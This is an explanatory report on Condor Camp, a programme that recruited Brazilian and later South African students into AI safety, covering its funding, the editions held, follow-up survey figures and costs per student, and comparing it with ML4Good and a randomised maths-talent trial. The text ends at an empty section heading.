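# Condor Camp: an AI safety camp for Brazilian students and what its organisers reported

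## What Condor Camp was, who ran it and who paid for it

Condor Camp was a residential programme that brought talented Brazilian university students together for about a week to learn about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. It began in 2022 inside Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that also helps new charitable projects get started. It later focused mainly on AI safety, which is research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. Its team, later called Condor Initiative, ran three camps for Brazilians and one in South Africa. The camp has since closed, according to *Latin America in Search of Its Stake in AI Safety*, a 2026 survey of the region. AI Safety Camp is a separate, older programme, now online, for researchers who want to work together on an open problem, according to LessWrong's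 *AI Safety Camp* page.

The camp grew out of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, and in particular out of longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Both movements put much effort into field-building, which means bringing people, skills and institutions into a young field rather than doing its research. In Brazil, the field hardly existed. Rethink Priorities' review of its longtermist work in 2022 credited students from the first camp with founding the country's first university group for effective altruism and its first for AI safety.

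Renan Araujo, a Brazilian lawyer, co-founded the camp and ran its first edition. According to his personal page, he worked on criminal justice reform and human rights before moving to the governance of new technology. Neither he nor Rethink Priorities names the other founder or founders in these accounts.

### A talent search in three steps

Araujo called the camp a "talent search project" in *Thoughts about AI safety field-building in LMIC*, a 2023 essay on low- and middle-income countries. A talent search finds unusually able people and steers them towards a field they might not have entered. The clearest statement of how the organisers expected this to work comes from the funding proposal that Condor Camp wrote in 2024 for its South African edition. They wanted to build a pipeline of people from the Global South equipped to work on AI safety, and they described three steps:

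1. Find talented students who are curious about AI safety but see no clear path to a career in it.
2. Inform and equip them, through sessions with specialists, career coaching and an introduction to the kinds of job that exist.
3. Help them "connect the dots" after the camp, with continuing support, openings to apply for and some social pressure to apply, so that they do so within six to twelve months.

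The organisers relied on a local group, AI Safety Cape Town, for the last step in South Africa, but in Brazil they had to help create such support. According to Dovetail's *Contributors* page, José Pedro Faustino, a University of São Paulo student who first heard of AI safety at the camp, built and taught CondorXL, a deep-learning programme for camp alumni. impactRIO, a student AI safety group in Rio de Janeiro, lists Condor Initiative among the organisations that supported its founding in July 2023.

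The organisers knew the plan could fail in three ways. Students might find the ideas too weird, so the organisers proposed presenting them in a scientific style and openly inviting criticism. The camp might miss the best candidates, so they proposed outreach to top universities and a rigorous selection. It might also spark interest without leading to further work, so they proposed small grants for projects after the camp.

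Counterfactual impact, the difference a programme made compared with what would have happened without it, is a harder problem. The doubt, according to Araujo's essay, is that the most talented people would get international opportunities anyway. The organisers responded by advertising to and selecting students who were new to AI safety. This is slightly at odds with the first step, which asks for students who are already curious about the subject. It also answers only part of the objection, because a student who is new to the field could still be so able that another programme would have recruited them a year later.

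### From existential risk to AI safety

The first camp's seminars covered AI safety, pandemics, biosecurity, global health and poverty, and animal welfare, according to Rethink Priorities' September 2022 announcement of its special projects programme. Global health and poverty and animal welfare are standard concerns of effective altruism but not existential risks. The stated aim of Araujo's team was to engage Brazilian talent for longtermist causes in general while supporting the country's effective altruism community.

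In his essay, Araujo explains why a camp of this kind would narrow its focus. Until November 2022, he wrote, field-builders in poorer countries mostly presented AI risk as one longtermist cause among several, alongside pandemics and nuclear weapons, and talked about future generations. That framing invites comparison with present-day problems, which are much more obviously pressing in a country like Brazil. Many organisers therefore avoided taking a clear position and introduced AI safety through more familiar causes. Araujo admitted he had done this more than once with Brazilians.

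Then ChatGPT appeared, and in March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published a widely discussed open letter on AI. People no longer needed a long introduction to the subject. Araujo reported that projects which had covered several causes were now shifting their focus to AI safety, and gave Condor Camp as his example.

By the third camp, AI safety had become the main theme. FGV, a Brazilian university, sent seven of the students, and its article *Condor Camp* describes masterclasses on governance and on alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), career panels, and project proposals for students to complete after the camp.

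Outsiders' descriptions of the camp changed more slowly than its programme, so they are a poor guide to what students heard in any given year. In late 2023 Rethink Priorities still described it as an annual immersion for discussing "the world's most pressing problems", and the camp's main funder used the phrase "topics related to existential risk" for both of its grants.

### The camps in order

The organisers do not appear to have published a report devoted to either of the first two camps, so the basic facts come from other documents.

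The pilot Condor Camp took place in Cusco, Peru, from 29 July to 3 August 2022, with 13 students, according to Rethink Priorities' review of 2022. The review also describes it as a 10-day workshop, although those dates span six days. Either the length or one of the dates is wrong, or the 10 days include something beyond the camp itself.

The second camp's date, place and size are not public. At the end of November 2022, Rethink Priorities listed another camp among the plans for 2023, so the second had not yet happened. By the time the organisers sought money for the South African camp of November 2024, they had already surveyed the second group of students twelve months after their camp. The second camp therefore took place between December 2022 and the autumn of 2023.

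The only clue to the location is a 2024 sign-up form, Condor Camp's *Condor Global Southeast Asia*, which lists earlier editions in Oxford, Mexico City, São Paulo and "Aranwa Valley". Mexico City hosted the third camp, and Aranwa Valley is probably where the Peruvian one took place. That leaves Oxford and São Paulo, but either may have hosted one of the organisers' shorter programmes instead.

FGV dates the third camp to 10–15 February but gives no year. It must be 2024 if the organisers held camps roughly once a year, and 2024 also fits the third group's six-month follow-up, which the organisers had finished before the South African camp. FGV counts 17 places for Brazilians.

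Later in 2024, Condor Initiative joined with ML4Good, a network of bootcamps that began in France in 2022, to hold a ten-day course in Brazil. The course was more technical than the camp. It was for people with some coding experience, who would build the language model GPT-2 from scratch and try out methods for interpreting how such models work internally. The South African camp followed in November. The sign-up form also advertised a three-day camp in Singapore that December, but the form isn't evidence that the camp took place.

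| Programme | Date | Place | Students | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First camp (pilot) | 29 July–3 August 2022 | Cusco, Peru | 13 | Rethink Priorities |
| Second camp | Between December 2022 and autumn 2023 | Not public | Not public | Inference from Rethink Priorities and Condor Camp |
| Third camp | 10–15 February, very probably 2024 | Mexico City | 17 places for Brazilians | FGV |
| Bootcamp with ML4Good | 18–28 July 2024 | Brazil | Not public | ML4Good |
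| South African camp | November 2024 | South Africa | 24 | Condor Camp |

### Rethink Priorities: first parent, then sponsor

Rethink Priorities had two different relationships with the camp, which its own documents do not always distinguish. In a mid-year update, Rethink Priorities (2022) put Condor Camp in a single list of projects that it was "fiscally sponsoring and operationally supporting". The September announcement separates incubated projects, which Rethink Priorities starts with its own staff and which later end or become independent, from sponsored projects, which outsiders run. It lists Condor Camp as incubated.

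Araujo joined Rethink Priorities as a researcher in February 2022, and the camp became his main project there. After the pilot and "a year of experiments", Carmen Medina succeeded him as director, and he stayed on as an adviser. In a testimonial on Rethink Priorities' *Existential Security Incubation* page, Medina credits the organisation with the camp's "conception, creation, and growth".

By the end of 2023, Rethink Priorities counted the camp among its fiscally sponsored projects. A fiscal sponsor is an established charity that lends a project its legal and tax status. Projects sponsored by Rethink Priorities could receive tax-exempt grants through it, hire staff through its legal entities, and leave accounting, payroll, contracts and legal compliance to its team. Rethink Priorities charged a fee for this but did not publish the rate in its call for new projects.

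The founders kept the authority to make their own decisions, while Rethink Priorities provided "operational support and fiduciary oversight", which made it responsible for the proper handling of the money. Projects also had to follow its rules on employment, harassment and conflicts of interest. The founders were responsible for fundraising. Rethink Priorities staff would review a grant application but would not write one or speak to funders on a project's behalf.

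In 2022, an employee of Rethink Priorities, on a team led by Linch Zhang, was responsible for decisions about students, curriculum and countries. From 2023 on, Condor's own leaders were responsible for them. Zhang also wrote the review of the pilot, judging that it had gone well "in several ways", so the review is an inside account. Zhang was fairly careful in it, preferring to speak of "outputs and outcomes" because any real impact of the team's work would come after 2022 and would need much more effort.

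### Who paid

Rethink Priorities has not said who paid for the pilot, but it must have paid part of the cost, since Araujo was on its staff. Zhang's team spent about $721,000 between January and November 2022, mostly on payroll, but the review does not list the camp's costs separately or show who paid for flights, rooms and speakers in Cusco.

The source of the pilot's money is unknown. The FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022, is one possibility, because it was giving freely to longtermist projects that year and Zhang had a role in recommending its grants. Zhang reports 16 such recommendations to 10 people and groups, but does not name Condor Camp as one of them. Zhang was also a guest manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, so the personal connection could suggest either fund.

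After the collapse, the camp was looking for funds. Araujo's essay describes the following months as a crisis in which grantmakers everywhere became slower and more cautious. It attributes the partial recovery mainly to Open Philanthropy, a large philanthropic funder, which had begun making grants again. Open Philanthropy's *Condor Camp* (2023) page records a grant of $301,197 in June 2023. Open Philanthropy followed it with $652,465 in 2024, bringing the total to $953,662. Good Ventures' *Condor Camp* (2024) page lists the second grant as part of that foundation's portfolio, made on Open Philanthropy's recommendation.

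That total doesn't give a reliable cost per student. Dividing it by the 30 places at the two Brazilian camps of known size gives almost $32,000 each, but 13 of those students went to Cusco ten months before the first grant, and the count leaves out the second camp, whose size is unknown. Knowing its size might not fix the estimate, because the second camp may also have taken place before June 2023.

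The amount spent on the camps is also unclear. Open Philanthropy describes both grants as support for a residential programme for Brazilian students, but gives no budget, end date or number of camps. Condor Initiative also had to pay staff and a sponsor's fee all year round, supported student groups, took part in the ML4Good bootcamp and committed $50,000 to the South African camp. It has not published accounts that show which of these the grants covered, or whether any of the money was left when the camp wound down.

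## The camps for Brazilian students and the follow-up surveys

FGV's article on the third camp, in Mexico City, is the only detailed public account of who attended a camp for Brazilians. The article also makes it possible to confirm that the camp was in 2024, because the students could go on to a Latin American conference on effective altruism that opened in Mexico City on 16 February 2024, the day after the camp ended.

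### Who came to Mexico City

The seven FGV students, who filled 41% of the 17 places for Brazilians, all attended the university's School of Applied Mathematics and held scholarships from its centre for developing mathematics and science. Besides the masterclasses and career panels, the students had workshops and "office hours", when they could ask the visiting specialists their own questions. Condor Camp says its usual programme also includes lightning talks, in which students teach one another something in a few minutes, and practical exercises with the speakers as mentors.

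Two students from earlier camps came back to help, João Lucas Duim as a mentor and another as a facilitator. According to his forum profile, Duim leads impactRIO, the Rio de Janeiro student group that Condor Initiative helped found, and wants to work on technical alignment research and building the AI safety community.

impactRIO kept a count of what its organisers and members applied for. Eleven applied to Condor Camp and five got in. The group also advertised the camp more widely, and six other students won places that way. It did not say which camp this was, but it was almost certainly the third: the group began only in July 2023, and it reported that the camp had invited one of its people as a mentor and another as a facilitator, just as FGV described. If so, impactRIO had a hand in filling as many as 11 of the 17 places. Some of those 11 must have come from outside FGV, which counted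 only seven of its own.

By its third year, the camp was drawing heavily on a network that its own team and alumni had helped to build. A field-builder would hope for this, but it makes the camp's results harder to interpret. impactRIO had taught a ten-session course on alignment in the second half of 2023, and some of its five successful applicants had probably taken it before they flew to Mexico, whereas most of the students in Cusco had been new to AI safety.

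In 2024 impactRIO could list only about five Brazilian researchers working on AI safety full time. It also reported that no other student at its university had known of the subject before the group started.

### What the organisers measured

Condor Camp surveyed the second group of students twelve months after their camp and the third group after six months. Of the people sent a survey, 70% answered. The organisers published the results in their 2024 funding proposal for South Africa and used them as evidence that the model deserved more money.

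The table gives the main results. Its last column restates each one for all the campers surveyed, assuming the published percentage refers only to those who answered.

| Outcome | Published figure | Possible share of all campers |
|---|---|---|
| In AI safety positions | 4% | 2.8–32.8% |
| Engaged in AI safety research | 23% | 16.1–46.1% |
| Working on AI safety community building | 25% | 17.5–47.5% |
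| Shifted towards AI safety careers | 32% | 22.4–52.4% |
| Found the camp very helpful for their careers | 47% | 32.9–62.9% |
| Agreed that the camp contributed to their progress in AI safety | 76% | 53.2–83.2% |

The ranges come from assuming that either none or all of the campers who didn't answer shifted towards AI safety careers. If 70 of 100 campers answered and 32% of those 70 shifted, that is 22.4 people, so the true share is 22.4% if none of the other 30 shifted and 52.4% if all of them did. The top of the range is implausible, because people who have taken up a subject are usually more willing to answer questions about it than people who have dropped it. For the same reason, the true share is more likely to be below 32% than above it.

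Condor Camp does not give the number of people behind any of these percentages. If 4%, 23% and 25% are shares of one group, rounded to the nearest whole number, that group must have at least 48 members (2, 11 and 12 out of 48). At a 70% response rate, 48 respondents would mean about 69 campers at the second and third camps together, but the third had only 17 places for Brazilians. Either the second camp was several times the size of the others, or the percentages are not all shares of the same group.

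The first three figures may cover the alumni of all three camps, whose careers the team could have followed without a survey. The first camp had 13 students and the third had 17, so a total of 48 would leave a plausible 18 for the second. The survey would then have gone to 35 people and brought in about 25 answers. Eight of 25 is exactly 32%, and 19 of 25 is exactly 76%, but no whole number out of 25 gives 47%, so this remains a guess. Still, the headline result about careers may rest on roughly eight students.

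The outcomes vary widely in commitment. As examples of AI safety positions, Condor Camp lists a research assistant job at GovAI, a centre that studies how to govern AI, and a fellowship at SPAR, a part-time programme that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers. The fellowship is closer to further training than to a job. The research included work on replicability and on applying optimal control theory, the mathematics of steering a system towards a goal, to AI safety. Two students wrote a handbook on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how the internal workings of a neural network produce its behaviour, and then started a class on it in FGV's bachelor's degree in AI. The class is probably the most substantial result on the list, since it could reach students who never attended a camp.

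The categories may also overlap. If nobody belonged to more than one, 52% of alumni held a position, were doing research or were building the community, but only 32% had shifted towards a career in AI safety. In that case, some people must have been active without changing their plans, or had already planned such a career. If the categories overlapped completely, only 25% were active.

A low figure for jobs is only weak evidence against the camp, because the campers were university students and many would still have been studying when they were surveyed. There were also few jobs in the region for them to apply for. *Latin America in Search of Its Stake in AI Safety* found no university laboratory in Latin America devoted to technical alignment, and concluded that the region's programmes for newcomers mostly lead people to opportunities elsewhere. A Brazilian graduate who wanted a full-time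 research post would usually have had to move abroad or find remote work.

Students were much more positive about the camp than their career changes would suggest. Looking back, 87.5% rated the usefulness of its activities and opportunities at four or five out of five. In the third group, 90% agreed that the camp had contributed to their progress, compared with 76% across the second and third groups combined. If the two groups gave similar numbers of answers, the figure for the second group was about 62%. The organisers may have improved the camp, and the third camp focused more firmly on AI safety. But the third group was also surveyed six months sooner after its camp, when memories were fresher and fewer plans had had time to fail. Surveying both groups the same length of time after their camps would have helped to separate these explanations.

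The third group's answers may also reflect events other than the camp. Its members could attend the conference in Mexico City straight afterwards, and the bootcamp with ML4Good ended about two weeks before the six-month mark. A student who went to all three would have found it hard to say which had affected them.

### What the students would have done anyway

None of these results shows counterfactual impact. Araujo himself raised the objection that the most able students would have found international openings anyway. The third camp is a good place to test this, because the seven FGV students already held scholarships for mathematical talent when Condor Camp found them.

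The objection combines two claims, though. A gifted mathematician in Rio would quite likely have had a chance to study or work abroad eventually. It is much less clear that the chance would have been in AI safety for someone from a country with about five full-time researchers in the field. José Pedro Faustino, the University of São Paulo student who later taught the camp's alumni, for example, had done undergraduate research on partial differential equations, so a career in mathematics was open to him anyway. After the camp he won a grant to study a deep-learning curriculum and then joined Dovetail, a group that works on the mathematical theory of agents. The camp plausibly changed the subject of his work more than his career prospects.

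Even so, he might have heard of AI safety elsewhere if he hadn't first heard of it at a camp. According to Araujo, public attention to the subject had also made it much easier for people to change careers by mid-2023. Students applied for the third camp after that change, so more of them would have entered the field without help than in 2022.

impactRIO's count shows some of the other ways in. Eight of its people applied to ML4Good's bootcamps and three succeeded. Five applied to the workshops of the Global Challenges Project, which introduces students to existential risk, and all five got in. Nine applied to EA Global, the main series of effective altruism conferences, and three got in. Someone whom Condor Camp turned down had other places to try. But Condor Initiative had supported impactRIO and helped run the Brazilian bootcamp, so without its work some of these alternatives might not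 have existed. The camp's own effect may be smaller than its alumni figures suggest, while the effect of the whole organisation is larger than that of the camp.

The organisers' direct evidence comes from asking the third group, and only that group, how likely they would have been to achieve similar outcomes without the camp. In response, 82% said "unlikely" or "very unlikely". Condor Camp took this to suggest a "uniquely significant impact" on career plans. If the group consisted of the 17 Brazilians, the figure must represent either nine out of 11 or 14 out of 17 respondents, so only two or three people gave a different answer.

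The main weakness is that the students were guessing what would have happened without the camp, and a larger sample would not have fixed this. Someone who remembers a vivid week in Mexico will easily trace later choices back to it, and will not think of the reading group they might have found or the recruiter they might have met had they stayed at home. The students also had a reason to be generous, because they owed the organisers some gratitude and might want their help again. The phrase "similar outcomes" is also vague. A student who had made a few friends and read some papers could truthfully call those outcomes unlikely without the camp, though they would matter little to a funder who hoped for new researchers.

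The answers are still some evidence of the camp's effect. If most of the group had said they would have ended up in the same place anyway, that would have been strong evidence against the camp, because they had good reason to say the opposite.

Counterfactual impact can also be negative. Araujo had met people from poorer countries who accepted the arguments for AI safety, emigrated to learn more on fellowships, and ended up in laboratories doing capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful. He did not say that any of them were Condor campers, and he noted that the line between safety and capabilities work is often unclear. But their stories made him take more seriously the possibility that field-building does harm. Someone who took this path could look like a success in a survey that measures only whether people have moved towards AI.

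### What a comparison group can show

A better test would compare participants with similar students who did not get the programme. *Developing Math Talent Worldwide* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2026) reports such a test of a different kind of talent programme. National mathematical Olympiad organisations in 44 countries nominated highly gifted secondary-school students, and 620 took part. Half received a place on an 18-week online course in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting, with live classes and graded homework, while the rest received an e-book on the same material and a study plan. The researchers sorted students into groups of four with similar scores on an entrance test, then chose two from each group at random for the course. Because the selection was random, the e-book students' results show roughly how the others would have done without the course.

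About 20 weeks after the start, everyone could sit the same specially written exam. The offer of a place raised scores by 0.16 standard deviations, a modest gain. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread. A gain of 0.16 would move a student from the middle of the group to a little above the 56th percentile.)

The average was low largely because many students hardly used the course. About half of those offered a place were active for a week or less, and only 15% kept going to the end, even though they were some of the strongest young mathematicians in their countries and there were cash prizes of $500 for the top third. The researchers could not have identified the persistent students in advance, because test scores, age, family background and other characteristics explained only about 9% of the variation in engagement.

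Agarwal and Gaule also estimated what the course did for students who used it. Simply comparing keen students with idle ones would mislead, since the keen ones might have learned more from the e-book too. So they divided the effect of the offer by the extra engagement that the offer produced:

$$\text{gain per month of engagement} = \frac{\text{effect of the offer on exam scores}}{\text{extra months of engagement caused by the offer}}$$

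The offer added about one month of engagement on average, so the estimated effect on scores is roughly 0.16 standard deviations per month and about 0.66 for the full course. This assumes that the offer affected scores only through engagement and that each month had about the same effect.

We can't use the trial to judge whether Condor Camp worked, because students are less likely to drop out of a residential week in Mexico City than an online course, and performance in a combinatorics exam is much easier to measure than a change of career. But the gap between having access to the course and continuing to work at it resembles one of the failures that Condor Camp's organisers feared, in which students become interested and then do nothing more. For a camp, that drop-off would come in the months after students go home.

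About 40% of the students in the trial missed the final exam. They tended to have scored lower on the entrance test and used their materials less. Among students on the course, each extra month of engagement was associated with a 12-percentage-point lower chance of missing the exam. This supports the suspicion that the 30% of Condor Camp alumni who did not reply were less involved than those who did.

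Missing data was less of a problem for Agarwal and Gaule, because students in both halves of the trial missed the exam at similar rates. Their main estimate counted a missing exam as zero. When they filled the gaps with middling scores instead, the benefit shrank but remained statistically significant. It narrowly lost significance only when they assumed that absent students would have scored at the 75th percentile of the comparison group. Condor Camp had no comparison group, so even a perfect response rate would not have shown how its participants would have fared without the camp.

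The researchers had expected the course to do most for students with few other opportunities, but found no sign of this. The estimated gain was larger in capital cities (0.27 standard deviations, against 0.05 elsewhere) and in countries with strong Olympiad records, although neither difference was statistically significant. This is awkward for talent searches in poorer countries, because hard-to-reach students won't necessarily benefit most from a programme, although they may well be the ones nobody else would have found.

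Agarwal and Gaule also had a stake in the programme, since they had co-founded the non-profit that ran it. Their result is more convincing than an organiser's survey because they registered the trial beforehand, chose students at random and used outcomes that did not depend on anyone's gratitude. One of these outcomes came from outside the programme. Thirty-nine of the students went on to the next International Mathematical Olympiad, where those who had been offered the course did better on combinatorics problems but no better on the rest.

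Condor Camp could have used the method by drawing lots among applicants who were all good enough for a place, then looking up both groups' jobs, publications and fellowships a year later. One camp would have been too small. If 10% of such applicants would move towards AI safety anyway and the camp raised this to 32%, the organisers would need about 50 students in each group, or roughly three camps of 17, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to reject some promising applicants at random, which conflicts with the purpose of a talent search. They could have limited the lottery to borderline applicants, but that would not have shown the camp's effect on the strongest ones.

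Following up the applicants who narrowly missed a place would have been cheaper but less reliable, because they presumably differed from those selected. Six of impactRIO's 11 applicants did not get in. They belonged to the same student group as the five who did and had also been interested enough to apply, but neither impactRIO nor Condor Camp appears to have published what those six did next.

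## The South African camp of November 2024: costs and survey results

In November 2024, Condor Initiative held a camp in South Africa, testing whether the model it had developed in Brazil would work in another country. This is the only camp for which the organisers published itemised spending, so its results can be compared with its cost.

### The plan

The organisers planned for 22 students to spend eight nights and seven full days at the camp, joined by four speakers from abroad, two local speakers, three volunteers and four organisers. In its funding proposal, Condor Camp put the cost at about $70,000, or roughly $3,180 per student.

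Condor Initiative committed $50,000 and asked for another $25,000 on Manifund, a website where charitable projects raise money in public. The $75,000 total was $5,000 more than the organisers' $70,000 figure, probably because that figure left out a $6,000 contingency reserve. Medina's Manifund account shows only $656 in matched donations for the project. The camp went ahead anyway, so Condor Initiative must have either put in more of its own money, much of which came from Open Philanthropy, or found donors elsewhere.

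The organisers listed five risks. Four would apply to a camp in any country, such as the risk that the ideas might seem too weird or that interest might lead nowhere. The fifth was that the Brazilian model might not suit South Africa, so they planned to involve local advisers and organisers and to adjust the selection process in response to feedback. The South African collaborators took on more of the operations than planned, partly because a member of Condor's team left to pursue other projects.

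### What the camp cost

Twenty-four students attended, and the organisers reported spending a total of $61,004.38, or about $2,542 per student. But the individual costs they published add up to $66,436.31, or about $2,768 per student. They do not explain the difference.

The stated total may leave out the later lines in the list. The first four (venue and catering, travel, merchandise and photography, and local contractors and speakers) add up to $61,008, less than four dollars from the stated total. This could be a coincidence, but it is a reason to prefer the higher figure.

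| Item | Planned | Spent |
|---|---|---|
| Venue, accommodation and catering | $32,000 | $37,853 |
| Travel | $14,000 | $10,955 |
| Speakers and local organisers or contractors | $12,500 | $10,900 |
| Merchandise, materials and photography | $2,200 | $1,300 |
| Liability insurance | $1,500 | No line |
| Project grants after the camp | $8,000 | No line |
| Staff food and accommodation before and after the camp | No line | $2,600 |
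| Post-camp survey assessment | No line | $1,420 |
| Hardware rental | No line | $472 |
| Miscellaneous, such as visa agents and anti-harassment training | No line | $936 |
| **Sum of the lines** | **$70,200** | **$66,436** |

According to Medina, the costs "ended up significantly lower" than planned. The stated total is 13% below the $70,000 budget, but the individual lines add up to only 5% below it. The missing $8,000 for project grants accounts for most of the first saving and all of the second. Excluding those grants, the organisers had budgeted about $62,000 and spent either $1,000 less or $4,000 more, depending on which total is used, on a camp with two extra students.

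The grants were one of the remedies for students becoming interested but doing nothing more. The organisers may have paid the grants later or from another budget, but they have published nothing to suggest they did.

The accounts also don't list the core team's salaries. The money for local contractors may have paid some of the South African organisers, but Condor's permanent staff had to design the programme, choose the students and find the speakers. Every $10,000 of their time would add about $417 to the cost per student.

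### Compared with an ML4Good bootcamp

ML4Good is a natural comparison because it runs residential AI safety courses of about the same length and had worked with Condor Initiative in Brazil a few months earlier. Carolina Oliveira, who then worked for ML4Good, told Gergő Gaspar in an interview that its bootcamps cost about €30,000 on average, usually for around 20 participants. That is about $1,610 per participant at the exchange rate used in a 2024 grant for one of the bootcamps. Condor's camp cost 58% more per student based on its stated total, and 72% more based on the sum of its line items.

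The two figures cover different things:

- **Travel.** ML4Good's participants normally pay for their own travel. Oliveira mentioned a cap of €180 on support for those who needed it. Condor spent $10,955 on travel, presumably for both students and speakers. Without this, its cost falls to about $2,310 per student, which is still well above ML4Good's.
- **Staff.** The largest cost of an ML4Good bootcamp is pay for its teachers, teaching assistants and sometimes a chef. Oliveira did not say whether the average also includes a share of the salaries of ML4Good's two full-time employees. Condor's accounts include local contractors and speakers but not its core team, so its true cost was higher than the published one.
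- **Venue.** Condor spent more on its venue and catering alone ($37,853) than ML4Good spent on an average bootcamp. Part of the reason is that Condor planned to bring so many people besides the students. If all 13 came, the venue and catering cost about $128 per person per night.

ML4Good's average may also be too low a benchmark for 2024. Open Philanthropy's *Effective Altruism Germany ML4Good Bootcamp 2024* page records a grant of €53,000 (about $57,000) for one ten-day bootcamp. *ML4Good Germany Camp 2024*, a participant's account, counts 25 participants, so the grant was about $2,280 per participant. Open Philanthropy also recommended $104,803 for two bootcamps in the UK.

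| Programme | Amount | Participants | Per participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML4Good, cheapest bootcamp Oliveira mentioned | €22,000 (about $23,700) | 20 | $1,180 |
| ML4Good, average | €30,000 (about $32,300) | About 20 | $1,610 |
| ML4Good Germany, 2024 grant | $57,000 | 25 | $2,280 |
| ML4Good UK, grant per bootcamp | $52,400 | 20 (assumed) | $2,620 |
| Condor South Africa, stated total | $61,004 | 24 | $2,542 |
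| Condor South Africa, sum of lines | $66,436 | 24 | $2,768 |

ML4Good may not have spent all of this grant, since Oliveira said that a bootcamp had cost at most about €40,000. But she also thought that bootcamps had probably cost more when ML4Good organised them one at a time, before it had full-time staff and established routines. Condor was in a similar position in South Africa, since it was running its first camp there and could not spread the preparation over several camps.

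ML4Good planned 12 bootcamps in the year of the interview. Good Ventures lists a later grant to ML4Good of about $954,911 over two years, nearly equal to the combined total of Open Philanthropy's two grants to Condor Camp. ML4Good had other support too, so the grant doesn't show how much each bootcamp cost, but it was clearly running courses on a larger scale than Condor ever did.

The programmes also looked for different people. ML4Good chooses about 20 participants from 130 to 150 applicants, and its interviews focus on their motivation and plans to work in AI safety. Condor deliberately looked for newcomers, so we should expect fewer of its participants to enter the field, even if the camp had a larger effect on those who did.

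### What the students did afterwards

Medina reported the results as percentages, which convert neatly into head counts out of 24:

| Result | Published figure | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for entry-level positions | 33% | 8 |
| Advanced to later stages of selection | 8% | 2 |
| Worked on local AI safety groups and other infrastructure | 25% | 6 |
| Took part in evaluations for the UK's AI Security Institute | 8% | 2 |

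The eight applicants tried for openings such as a fellowship at Anthropic, an AI company, and one run by Impact Academy, which places people with AI safety organisations. All eight passed the initial screening. "Entry-level" somewhat understates the level of these openings. Impact Academy's *Launching applications for the Global AI Safety Fellowship* describes a fully funded research programme of three to six months for "exceptional" scientific and technical talent from around the world. Two applicants reached the later stages, a respectable result for students who had recently entered the field. Medina does not say whether either got a place.

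The spending lines add up to about $33,200 for each of the two people who advanced, or $30,500 using the stated total. The cost of producing an AI safety researcher could be much higher if neither person was successful. These figures also assign the whole cost of the camp to a single result. The sum of the spending lines is equivalent to $8,300 per applicant or $11,100 per person working on local groups.

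The camp's most concrete result is two AI safety groups. Four participants founded one at the University of the Witwatersrand, and two founded one at Stellenbosch University. Medina describes the groups as the first university AI safety groups. If they last, they could reach many more students than the camp did. The Brazilian camps had a similar effect, and there too 25% of alumni were working on community building.

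The four results overlap, because the two people who advanced were among the eight applicants, and some applicants may also have founded groups or worked on evaluations. Between eight and 16 of the 24 students therefore did at least one of these things. That is a good rate for a one-week camp, but Medina does not say how long after the camp the team collected the information. The camp has closed, so the organisers are unlikely to publish a follow-up.

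Some of the credit belongs to AI Safety Cape Town, the camp's local partner, through which the two students joined the evaluations for the UK institute. It also taught students itself, and its co-founder, Leo Hyams, used Manifund to seek money to pay the teaching assistants on an AI safety course. Some campers might have entered the field through AI Safety Cape Town without the camp, but Medina reports no comparison group that would show how many.

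South Africa has since gained other programmes. AI Safety South Africa ran a three-month research fellowship for 10 people in Cape Town, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*. ML4Good scheduled a technical bootcamp and a governance bootcamp in the country for April 2026. A student leaving a camp there today would have more programmes to apply for nearby than Condor's students had in 2024.

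### How many people answered the closing survey

The students rated the camp 4.71 out of five overall, 4.63 for the usefulness of its activities and 4.59 for its preparation and organisation. Their average rating was lower, at 4.06, when they compared it with similar experiences for highly talented students.

The answers behind that average were split. Seven participants gave the camp three out of five on this comparison, which presumably means they thought it was about as good as the alternatives. Medina reports that these seven were 38.89% of respondents, so 18 people must have answered. For the average to be 4.06, at least eight of the other 11 must have given it five.

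The missing answers do not cast much doubt on the overall rating. The average of 4.71 is consistent with 17 students having answered, and if the other seven had each given three out of five, it would still have been about 4.2. The missing answers matter much more for the organisers' comparison of students' worries before and after the camp.

Before the camp, 15 people saw a lack of knowledge as a barrier to entering AI safety, and afterwards eight did. The number worried about funding rose from five to 10. Medina reported the figures from both surveys as percentages of 25, although 24 students attended. The opening survey may have included someone who did not come, but this can't explain a base of 25 in the closing survey.

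The ratings suggest a smaller closing survey. An average of 25 whole-number answers is always a multiple of 0.04, and none of the four published averages is. All four fit between 16 and 18 answers. If 18 people also answered the closing questions about barriers, the changes look quite different:

| Perceived barrier | Before, out of 25 | After, as published | After, if 18 answered |
|---|---|---|---|
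| Lack of knowledge | 15 (60%) | 8 (32%) | 8 (44%) |
| Lack of contacts | 11 (44%) | 9 (36%) | 9 (50%) |
| Unclear career path | 11 (44%) | 8 (32%) | 8 (44%) |
| Funding | 5 (20%) | 10 (40%) | 10 (56%) |

The last column is an inference, because the organisers may have asked about barriers on a separate form that more people answered. If the inference is right, most of the apparent reduction in worries disappears. Concern about knowledge still falls, but by 16 percentage points rather than 28. Concern about career paths does not change, and concern about contacts rises slightly.

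Even the fall in concern about knowledge is uncertain. The number of worried people dropped by seven, but on this reading seven fewer people answered the survey. If all seven were still worried, concern did not fall. The published counts don't rule out this extreme case.

Medina also reported a 12% increase in career goals related to AI safety, which would be three people out of 25. She did not publish the counts, so readers cannot recalculate this result for a smaller closing survey.

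The rise in concern about funding is much harder to explain by a drop in responses, because the number of worried people doubled. Students may have worried more because they had just learned what a career in AI safety involves, including how hard it is to pay for further study or unpaid projects, so the rise need not mean that the camp went badly. But it makes the missing $8,000 more important, since small grants after the camp would have addressed the one worry that clearly grew.

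## What the organisers learned about building the field, and why the camp did not last

The organisers had worried about money long before the students in South Africa did. Araujo described those worries in his essay on low- and middle-income countries, which he posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in mid-2023. He drew on about a year of Condor Camp and on conversations with dozens of people running similar projects, many of whom were building effective altruism groups rather than working on AI safety. He used "low- and middle-income countries" to mean countries with practically no AI safety field, and he admitted that this grouped together very different places. He called the essay a rough draft, and he was fairly confident about his account of what had changed but less confident about his advice.

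### Growth, crisis and sudden attention

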